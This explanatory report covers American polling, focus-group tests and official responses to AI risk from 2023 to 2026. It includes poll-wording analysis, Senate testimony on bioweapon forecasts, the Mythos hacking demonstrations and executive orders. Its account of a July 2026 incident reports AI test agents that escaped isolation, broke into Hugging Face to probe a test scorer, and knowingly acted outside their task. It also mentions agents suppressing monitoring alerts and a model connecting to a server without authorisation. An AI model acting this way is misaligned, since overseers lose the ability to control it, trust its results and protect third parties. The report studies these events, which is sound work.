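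The 73% is easy to misread because of the question's wording. Quinnipiac asked respondents how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A person who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be somewhat concerned that it is possible, and 35% chose "somewhat". The March poll asked only about concern with AI in general, so there is no earlier figure to show whether the summer's warnings raised this one.

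In a late-September survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

### How wording changes the answer

Quinnipiac and Gallup asked similar questions within about seven weeks of each other in the spring of 2026, and the answers differ greatly.

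| | More harm | Equal amounts | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 55% | not offered | 34% | 11% |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | 39% | 52% | 9% | – |

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that used random samples, including one by Gallup and one by Quinnipiac. All five found more negative than positive answers about AI, but a middle option drew many people away from both sides. A majority of Americans said AI does more harm than good in the Quinnipiac survey, but not in the Gallup survey.

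The middle option reduced the "more good" share more than the "more harm" share. The "more good" share was 25 points (almost three-quarters) lower in Gallup's poll than in Quinnipiac's, while the "more harm" share was 16 points (less than a third) lower. Apparently, many people who lean towards optimism when they have to choose are close to neutral. Among people who took a side, 62% chose harm in Quinnipiac's poll and 81% (39 / 48) did in Gallup's. A campaigner could therefore use the Gallup poll to show either mild or very lopsided pessimism, depending on whether they counted the middle group.

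The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the middle option, because Quinnipiac asked by telephone about people's own lives and Gallup asked online about AI in general. The difference in subject probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years, but only 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. A question about AI in general should therefore get more negative answers than one about daily life, yet Gallup's figure was much lower than Quinnipiac's. To measure the effect exactly, a pollster would have to offer the middle option to only a random half of one sample.

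### The midterm elections

How voters ranked AI as an issue in the November 2026 midterms also depended on how pollsters asked. In Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center* (2026), registered voters named in their own words the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. In July, 29% named an economic issue, 9% government ethics and reform, and 7% immigration, and AI was not among the leading answers. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that 28% of respondents named economic problems that month and almost none named technology.

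When Navigator let people pick their top five issues from a list in October, 21% included AI, about the same as crime or taxes. By comparison, 61% picked inflation and the cost of living, 44% picked jobs and the economy, and 41% picked health care. Because people could pick five issues, the 21% figure is not evidence that AI would decide many votes.

In CBS News' exit polls, reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters said that AI data centres were a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. Buchanan, by contrast, found that AI ranked last, at 1%, among the things that drove votes. The two findings are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors but has only one main reason for a vote. Like the ballot measures, the exit polls are better evidence about local building than about AI risk.

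Most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. In Ohio, according to CBS News (2026) exit polls, these voters backed the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won the Senate seat. But Brown also led among independents, younger voters and people who rated the economy badly, and many of these were probably the same people. Elsewhere, most self-described Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, but not strongly enough to outweigh party loyalty, and they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Democrats who already disliked data centres would also look the same in the exit poll as voters whom the issue had won over.

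### Why a rise after an event does not identify the claim

When a poll figure rises after an event, three things may have contributed:

change in the poll = effect of the event + effect of everything else in the same period + sampling error

A larger sample reduces only the last of these. Navigator's 10-point rise in two months is too large to be chance, but several developments overlapped with it. News coverage of the break-in continued through August, and warnings about rogue agents were prominent in September. At the end of that month, President Trump held a summit with the heads of leading AI companies. Candidates were also arguing over data centres, and the campaign prompted people to think about what Congress should do. Any of these could have added a few points, and the series has no comparison group of Americans who missed them.

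Shifts in opinion caused by politics can also be mistaken for reactions to AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026. Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans in 2026, the reverse of 2024. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the surveys, so some of the increase probably reflected people's views of the new administration. Support for more regulation may have changed for similar reasons.

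Pollsters could narrow the possible explanations by asking more often. If a survey is in progress when news breaks, researchers can compare people who answered in the days before with those who answered in the days after. Little else changes in that time, although late respondents may differ from early ones. Asking whether respondents had heard of the event is less useful, because people who follow AI news closely were probably already more worried.

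Even a well-timed poll would measure the combined effect of everything in a news story. A report that AI agents broke into a company describes an incident and shows what the agents can do, and journalists usually add an expert's prediction of what might come next. Similarly, many Americans in 2023 encountered ChatGPT and warnings about it in the same news reports. Only an experiment that randomised which of these elements people saw could separate their effects.

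## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Unlike a forecast, the break-in was an event that had already happened, with a named victim. Within weeks, a message-testing firm had used it in a script in place of warnings from company heads, and officials were citing it in letters and subpoenas.

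### What the agents did

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports an investigation for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined the attack. Their assigned task was a hard security test, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

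OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) agrees on the main points. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's scorer did not make. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED noted that the agents had been told to hack, but not to leave the test environment.

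Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day. The intruders reached five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement cited in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published its full report, which called the incident a "warning shot" and said many other companies' models would soon have similar abilities. Anyone who read the report's account of the incident therefore also read a claim about the speed of AI progress.

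Wijk and his two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed one week of the agents' activity. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading, and OpenAI could redact confidential details. Neither they nor OpenAI reported that any agent set out to hurt people.

### The dial tests

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. The firm tested scripts on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The main script argued for AI safety rules. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to future catastrophes, and ended with six proposed measures. A rival script gave the optimistic case for AI.

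Engagious's July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as the reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the break-in, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and writes that participants no longer saw warnings about future dangers as fearmongering.

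The break-in seems to have made little difference to support for the six measures, because participants had already supported them in July whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures were:

- government testing of AI systems for risks
- mandatory reporting of incidents
- a "kill switch" for shutting down AI in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
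- more say for citizens over data centres

In August, conservatives still preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation," and they accepted government regulation grudgingly. Liberals liked the measures too, but some expected companies to flout them. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men worried that rules for American companies would not bind China, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

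### How much the August result can support

Engagious gives no group sizes and no ratings for either script, so readers can't tell how large the "sizable" effect was. If 50 conservatives had taken part in each round, the smallest difference between the rounds that the test could reliably detect, on a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, would be

2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.28

or 28 percentage points. A smaller gap could easily be chance. Participants also talked to one another, so one horrified person could have influenced the rest of a group's comments, though less so the ratings they gave while listening.

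The firm had no control group and changed more than one thing between the rounds. The claim that AI makes people dumber had done poorly because users didn't think it applied to them, and the firm replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction or Hollywood, which may by itself have made sceptics more receptive.

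Even if those edits had no effect, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the break-in, because the firm replaced the executives' warnings with it. The warnings may have put conservatives off. If, hypothetically, they lowered conservatives' ratings by 5 points on a 100-point dial and the account of the break-in raised them by 5, the August script would score 10 points higher, and half of that gain would come from no longer mentioning Musk, Altman and Amodei. The July groups also met a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so a few participants may already have known about the break-in.

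A four-way randomised test, like the one the Oxford articles needed, could separate these effects. If 600 of 1,200 conservatives heard about the break-in and the other 600 did not, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 8 points.

The report doesn't name a client. The firm says on Engagious' website that it will "test, refine, and validate" a customer's message, and the report calls the optimistic script the "opposition", so the client was probably an organisation that wants AI regulation. This matters most for the optimistic script. Participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and growth, but if people who favour regulation wrote it, its failure may be weak evidence of how a technology company's own advertisement would do. The finding about the break-in is somewhat less suspect, because the firm had not expected that result. The firm had hypothesised that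 starting with present harms would earn enough trust to make catastrophe plausible, but it reports that this was not enough without a real example.

### Larger surveys

No larger study appears to have compared people given an account of the break-in with a control group. The surveys taken before and after it are mostly about policy, and their results, like those of the July groups, indicate that support for safeguards didn't depend on it. In June, 86% of 1,007 likely voters told the AI Policy Institute (2026) that they wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. On 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement, Verasight published its finding that 89% wanted independent review of such systems. Support for independent safety standards in September was about as high. The questions differ, so a change of a few points could have gone unnoticed, but support was already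 too high to rise much.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers the best baseline for measuring a change in concern. The center asked its core questions of 1,330 adults in February and March and of 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. The second wave ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so it can't show the effect of the break-in. A third wave of similar size could reliably detect a change of about 5 points, but other events since July would complicate the comparison.

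The magazine *The Argument* had discussed the possibility of such an event in June. One participant worried that only a crisis would make voters care more about AI. Another compared AI with abortion, where polls had not shown how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. The comparison may overstate the break-in's likely effect on voters, because the end of *Roe* changed what millions of women could do, whereas few Americans could have noticed the attack in their own lives. That may be why AI became a higher priority for voters after July while the share expecting harm in daily life did not rise.

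### Why an event may persuade where a forecast does not

One explanation is the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example. Trippenbach and colleagues used it to explain why extinction messages do badly, since a forecast gives people no example to recall. In August most participants had no memory of the break-in, so the script gave them an example minutes before they judged the risk. If this explanation is right, the effect should fade as people forget the story and return when it is in the news again. Nobody has tested this, because the groups met only once.

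The break-in also counters the objection that the danger is science fiction. Participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, which could have been a reason to dismiss the danger, but the script could point to something similar that had already occurred. A warning from Altman about the future can't be defended that way.

The break-in is good evidence that AI systems can get around their limits and cooperate without being told to, which sceptics could previously call speculation. It is much weaker evidence that such systems would kill people, since these agents were trying to pass a test and nobody was hurt. Concluding that AI could cause a catastrophe also requires assuming that future systems will be far more powerful and either indifferent or hostile to human life. The August participants may have accepted those assumptions without examining them, so a well-argued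 rebuttal could undo some of the effect.

A third explanation is distrust of the people who issue the warnings. In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. The July break-in may have raised the first figure, but suspicion of the industry was already common. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought industry-drafted regulations were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. People who suspect the companies' motives could hear an executive's warning as a sales pitch about how powerful the product is.

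An account of the break-in relies less on executives' word, because the victim reported it first and OpenAI was admitting its own failure. It still relies partly on the company, because what the public knows about the agents' motives comes from records that OpenAI held and chose to share. Distrust of executives also doesn't explain why liberals found them fairly convincing in July. Perhaps liberals took the warnings as admissions against interest, or were already more worried and needed less persuading.

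### Letters, subpoenas and a Senate inquiry

Officials of both parties responded, and at first most treated the break-in as a security failure. On 31 July, Ogles (2026), the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Altman about the limits of models' safeguards and the security of testing environments. His tone was cooperative, and he said he looked forward to working with the industry. In August, Representative Casar's office went further in a letter calling for hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails to prevent a repeat.

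Attorneys general in Republican states described the break-in as corporate negligence. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August and cited a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". The phrase "massive artificial intelligence data breach" appears in its title. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird belonged to a coalition of states that said OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe posed an imminent risk of substantial harm to their residents. States routinely investigate data breaches, so these steps don't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind about AI escaping human control.

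OpenAI's report on 26 August showed that the company had failed to act on several warning signs, including an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A letter of 9 September from the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, cited "new evidence" of a wider effort by the agents to evade safeguards and monitoring. He also objected that OpenAI had reportedly restricted independent auditing, and that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was reportedly harder to audit and more prone to deception.

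That week Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs the Senate's disaster management subcommittee, opened an inquiry with 16 questions for Altman to answer by 1 October. One reason he gave in his letter was OpenAI's conduct, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). He called it "reckless" not to take more drastic action once researchers knew that agents had gone rogue, and complained that the company had redacted important details. According to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, he also wrote that the outside investigators had limited visibility into the attack, and asked what would happen if agents hacked banks or utilities and who is liable "when AI goes rogue".

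Hawley's other reason for the inquiry was a forecast. He wrote that three Anthropic researchers had said that week that there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. The inquiry came seven weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, two weeks after the company's report and within days of the researchers' statements. The timing suggests that news of the break-in alone was not enough to prompt the inquiry, but can't show whether the report or the warnings mattered more. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, that same week, sources close to the negotiations attributed a bipartisan Senate bill largely to one researcher's resignation.

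Several of these officials already wanted AI regulation. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a federal licensing system for advanced AI in 2023. On 6 August, the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), which presented the break-in as the case for a mandatory shutdown mechanism. In September, Lieu made the same demand in response to the researcher's resignation. The two events may have given him better opportunities to argue for the mechanism without changing his view of the risk. Officials who were unmoved had no reason to write a letter, so the published letters can't show how many people in Congress the break-in persuaded.

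### California's lawsuit

California has taken the most serious step so far. Rob Bonta, the state's Democratic attorney general, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, alleging that it misled the public about its safety practices in violation of the state's unfair business practices law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit also alleges that the company's conduct is a "public nuisance" because it endangers infrastructure, institutions and the public.

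*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report a month later which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. The report's finding is a general claim about capability, but in the lawsuit it supports the argument that the danger is continuing, which helps justify a court order.

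Bonta also had information that the public lacked, which may be why an official seems more alarmed than voters. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The suit asks for orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would come to

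80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations, but the orders are likely to matter more. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That is a defence of OpenAI, but it also implies that the problem is not confined to one careless company.

A lawsuit needs a defendant, an act and someone exposed to harm, and the break-in had all three. Bonta could not have sued over a prediction that superintelligence will arrive in 2030, even if he had found it just as alarming as the break-in. The law may therefore be part of the reason that incidents lead to more official action than forecasts do.

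### The European Commission

The European Union already had a law that might apply, the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces it, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the requests on 14 October. They concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

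Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a reason broader than either incident, saying that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The office's enforcement powers had begun only in August, so it might have questioned the companies even without the incidents, though probably later and on other subjects.

The legal basis is uncertain because both incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

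## Bioweapon and hacking claims before Congress, 2023 to 2026

Officials responded to the Hugging Face break-in after it had happened, but heads of AI companies have also come to Congress with claims about what AI could do before anyone was harmed. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had already found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Lawmakers expressed alarm in much the same words about Amodei's forecast and the Mythos demonstration, but a mandatory federal rule followed the forecast, while the demonstration led only to a voluntary scheme.

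### Altman's testimony, May 2023

Sam Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal, with Hawley as its senior Republican. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman said his worst fear was that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but he gave no date for any danger. He asked for an agency to license the most capable models. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed him to name the abilities that should require a licence. Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to "help create novel biological agents". He added that a limit on computing power would be easier to write into law but less accurate than a limit based on abilities.

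The senators did not always understand Altman's warning as he meant it. Blumenthal read out Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant job losses, which Blumenthal called "my biggest nightmare". Altman responded by talking about jobs, and another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had still not told the senators his worst fear.

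Most of the questions concerned elections, copyright, privacy and children, though John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could kill everyone. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI models to nuclear power plants and favoured an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Of the three witnesses, only IBM's resisted a new agency. Licensing therefore had support from both parties before anyone had told the subcommittee when a biological attack might happen.

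### Amodei's forecast, July 2023

Amodei testified on 25 July. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) divides the risks of AI into short-term, medium-term and long-term. He thought the long-term risks, including a threat to humanity as a whole, were at least potentially real but too abstract and distant to make policy about directly. He asked the senators to concentrate on what could happen in two to three years.

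Amodei's evidence came from a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find with a search engine or in textbooks. The study found that the AI systems of 2023 could supply some of that knowledge, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei argued that, by straightforward extrapolation, there was a substantial risk that systems would supply all the missing pieces in two to three years unless developers added safeguards. When Hawley asked for recommendations at the end of the hearing, Amodei placed the risk in 2025 and 2026, with some chance of 2024.

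The extrapolation started from a rule of thumb. The power of an AI system, he wrote, is roughly the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the training methods. He put the yearly growth of the first at two to five times, with chip speed doubling every one to two years and efficiency doubling every year. Taken together, these give

slowest growth = 2 × √2 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times a year

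fastest growth = 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year

So a system trained two to three years later would have between 32 times (two years at the slowest rate) and 8,000 times (three years at the fastest) as much behind it. Neither figure shows how much is needed to fill the gaps in a would-be attacker's knowledge. The date was an expert judgment informed by a trend, and the senators had little means of checking it. Amodei described the study only in outline and offered private briefings on the details. He said the officials he had already briefed all found the results disquieting.

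The other two witnesses made broader claims. Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, wrote in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of ability. He told the senators that this could be a few years or a few decades away, and that five years was worrying because it might be too little time to prepare. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that AGI could cause catastrophe, even human extinction, because nobody yet knew how to control it. He also proposed a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. Three years later, after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Lieu demanded a mandatory shutdown mechanism.

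### How the senators replied

Blumenthal was the most receptive. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the July hearing, he said that people in Connecticut kept calling AI "scary" and that the witnesses' written testimony had "reinforced" such fears. He cited the two-year timeline as a reason to act quickly. But he had already said, before any witness spoke, that the country needed a regulatory agency.

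He also stretched the forecast from biological misuse to superhuman AI. Later in the hearing he said that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away" and that he thought all three witnesses agreed. But Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for biological misuse, and he expected truly autonomous systems to take somewhat longer. Bengio repeated that it could be a few years or a couple of decades.

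Hawley listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. He began by questioning Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press reported as a $300 million investment for at least 10% of the company. His own nightmare was a few corporations controlling AI. In his second round he asked about chips, Taiwan and China. He never asked about biological attacks. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked mainly about fake election content and scams, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked mainly about privacy and musicians.

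TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported that senators of both parties had expressed alarm about AI-assisted biological attacks, but in the transcript Blumenthal did most of the talking about them. No senator said the testimony had changed their mind. Within weeks Blumenthal and Hawley proposed their licensing system for advanced AI, but the May hearing had already laid the groundwork for it.

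### The biology threshold

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*. Among other things, it required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations. OpenAI had used more than that, roughly 3 × 10²³, to train GPT-3 in 2020. Developers had to include the results of any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain or could find and exploit software flaws.

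In *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said readers might be surprised to find rules on DNA synthesis in an order about AI. The center took the rules as a sign that the White House considered biological risk a major concern.

Amodei's warning may have contributed. He had briefed officials, and in his testimony he asked that testing give top priority to threats to national security, such as the misuse of biology. But he was not the only source of the idea. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, had raised similar concerns in the Senate in March, as Amodei noted. Four days before the July hearing, the White House had announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, which included testing of this kind.

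The lower threshold also addressed a somewhat different danger from the one Amodei described. Anthropic had studied language models, which might explain known techniques to an unskilled person. Models trained on DNA sequences are tools for specialists, and the worry is that they could help design something new. The order's reporting rule on tests for biological weapons is closer to his testimony than its well-known threshold.

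In April 2024, senators of both parties cited the order's focus on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks when they made a case for federal oversight of the most advanced models in a letter published by Sen. Jack Reed (2024). Congress did not pass a law creating that oversight.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to do so, saying the order hindered innovation. Nothing suggests that the new administration had examined the biological risk and found it smaller. The forecast had led to an executive order, which the next president could cancel without Congress.

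### What tests of the biology claim found

The first public studies found that language models gave attackers little added help. In January 2024 RAND reported an exercise in which small teams planned a simulated biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and some with the internet alone. Experts judged the two sets of plans about equally viable. The same month OpenAI reported a randomised test with 50 trained biologists and 50 students. Those with GPT-4 and the internet gave slightly more accurate answers than those with only the internet, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

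The OpenAI test was too small to settle much. With 25 biologists in each group, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was

2.8 × √(2 / 25) ≈ 0.79 standard deviations

which is large. Both studies also tested models from 2023, which Amodei had said were incomplete and unreliable helpers. They count against anyone who thought those models were already dangerous, and hardly at all against his forecast for 2025 and 2026.

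Later evidence appeared more worrying. In April 2025 the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory work, reported that OpenAI's o3 model answered 44% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialities. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people with a basic scientific education. In the company's own small trial, participants who used the model scored 63% on a planning task, against 25% for those with only the internet. OpenAI took a similar precaution with a new product in July.

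A laboratory trial that summer tested whether such knowledge helps novices do the work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little experience attempted standard procedures that stand in for the skills involved but use no dangerous material. Four people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but not significantly.

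So few people finished that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. With about 76 people per group, AI would have had to raise completion from about 6% to about 21%. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

On this evidence, Amodei's dates were fairly accurate for the knowledge AI can supply but unproven for the attacks it could enable. Public tests will probably never settle the second point, because nobody can show that a novice with a chatbot can build a biological weapon without somebody coming close to building one. Evaluators have to use quizzes, plans and harmless substitutes instead, which all leave room for doubt.

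### The Mythos demonstration

Software flaws are much easier to verify. When an AI model identifies a possible flaw in a program, the program's maker can confirm it and repair it. Anthropic announced that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws previously unknown to the software's makers, many of them critical, and that there were flaws in every major operating system and web browser. At first Anthropic published technical details for only a subset. It also limited access to the model to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first.

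Amodei had also said in his 2023 testimony that misuse similar to the biological kind might be possible in cybersecurity, and Executive Order 14110 had required reports on that risk. Senators had shown even less interest in the cybersecurity part of his forecast.

On 16 April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reproduced by Rep. Dave Min, says that many members openly worried about Mythos and its apparent ability to hack banks and government agencies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said of Congress, "I don't have faith in this institution". He feared that it would put no safeguards in place and that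 in ten years the house would be on fire.

Members raised many worries besides Mythos, including federal workers' use of chatbots, fake pornography, energy consumption and the war with Iran. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. Nobody in the report said that Mythos had changed their mind.

The clearest reaction by a lawmaker to something seen firsthand came in June, after Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, attended a closed demonstration of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026), Anthropic had Mythos search a bank's software for a weakness and use it to take money out of accounts. The model then found and repaired the same flaw. "They showed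 us what it could do, and it's scary," Garbarino said afterwards.

He linked his alarm to the demonstration more directly than senators did in any of their 2023 remarks. But we don't know what he thought beforehand, and a company chose what he saw. The second half of the demonstration also suggested a different conclusion, that owning such a model may be the best defence against one.

### The federal response

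President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, more than three weeks before Garbarino's visit was reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a scheme in which developers may let the government examine a new model for 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order told agencies to design a classified test to decide which models the scheme covers. It also set up a clearinghouse for information about flaws and directed them to modernise their networks with advanced AI tools.

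| | Order 14110 (October 2023) | Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Models that show enough hacking ability in a classified test |
| Developers' part | Must report on training and safety tests | May offer a model for 30 days of review |
| Risks addressed | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, plus bias, fraud and job loss | Mainly cyberattacks |

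The new order bases its threshold on what a model can do, as Altman had preferred in 2023. Such a threshold was easier to write once a model had shown the ability in question. But the scheme is weaker because it cannot compel companies to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned of that gap, and also that the criteria might be too narrow or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also leaves its central term, "covered frontier model", undefined and relies on existing budgets.

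The order's timing and focus on software flaws suggest that Mythos prompted it, but this is not certain because the order was the latest in a series on AI and cybersecurity. The administration also went beyond voluntary measures in one case, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Meanwhile, Kelley (2026) reported in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* that other officials had considered having the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency scan federal networks with the model. Two weeks later, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that tests of Mythos had found flaws in secret government systems. The officials responsible therefore no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word for the claim.

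By the autumn, after the Hugging Face break-in, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, urged the administration to go beyond a voluntary scheme and adopt mandatory federal standards and independent testing, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. They wanted agencies to check whether models could escape the isolated environments where developers test them.

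The two senators gave their reasons in a second letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on 17 November. They listed four recent developments:

- AI had uncovered decades-old flaws in PHP, software that millions of websites use, and some governments and companies had shut down their sites to make repairs.
- Major US banks had found unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts and sometimes could not tell whether the customer had sent them.
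- Companies and financial institutions in Japan had suffered a series of cyberattacks and large data leaks.
- In a security test, a Chinese model had tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation, though the senators acknowledged that this did not prove malicious intent.

Each item is an event or a test result, not a forecast of when more powerful AI will arrive. The senators did make a claim about speed, but it was about current AI, which they said can find weaknesses and help attackers exploit them "faster than many organizations can respond". Part of their remedy was AI tools that find flaws, test repairs and block attacks.

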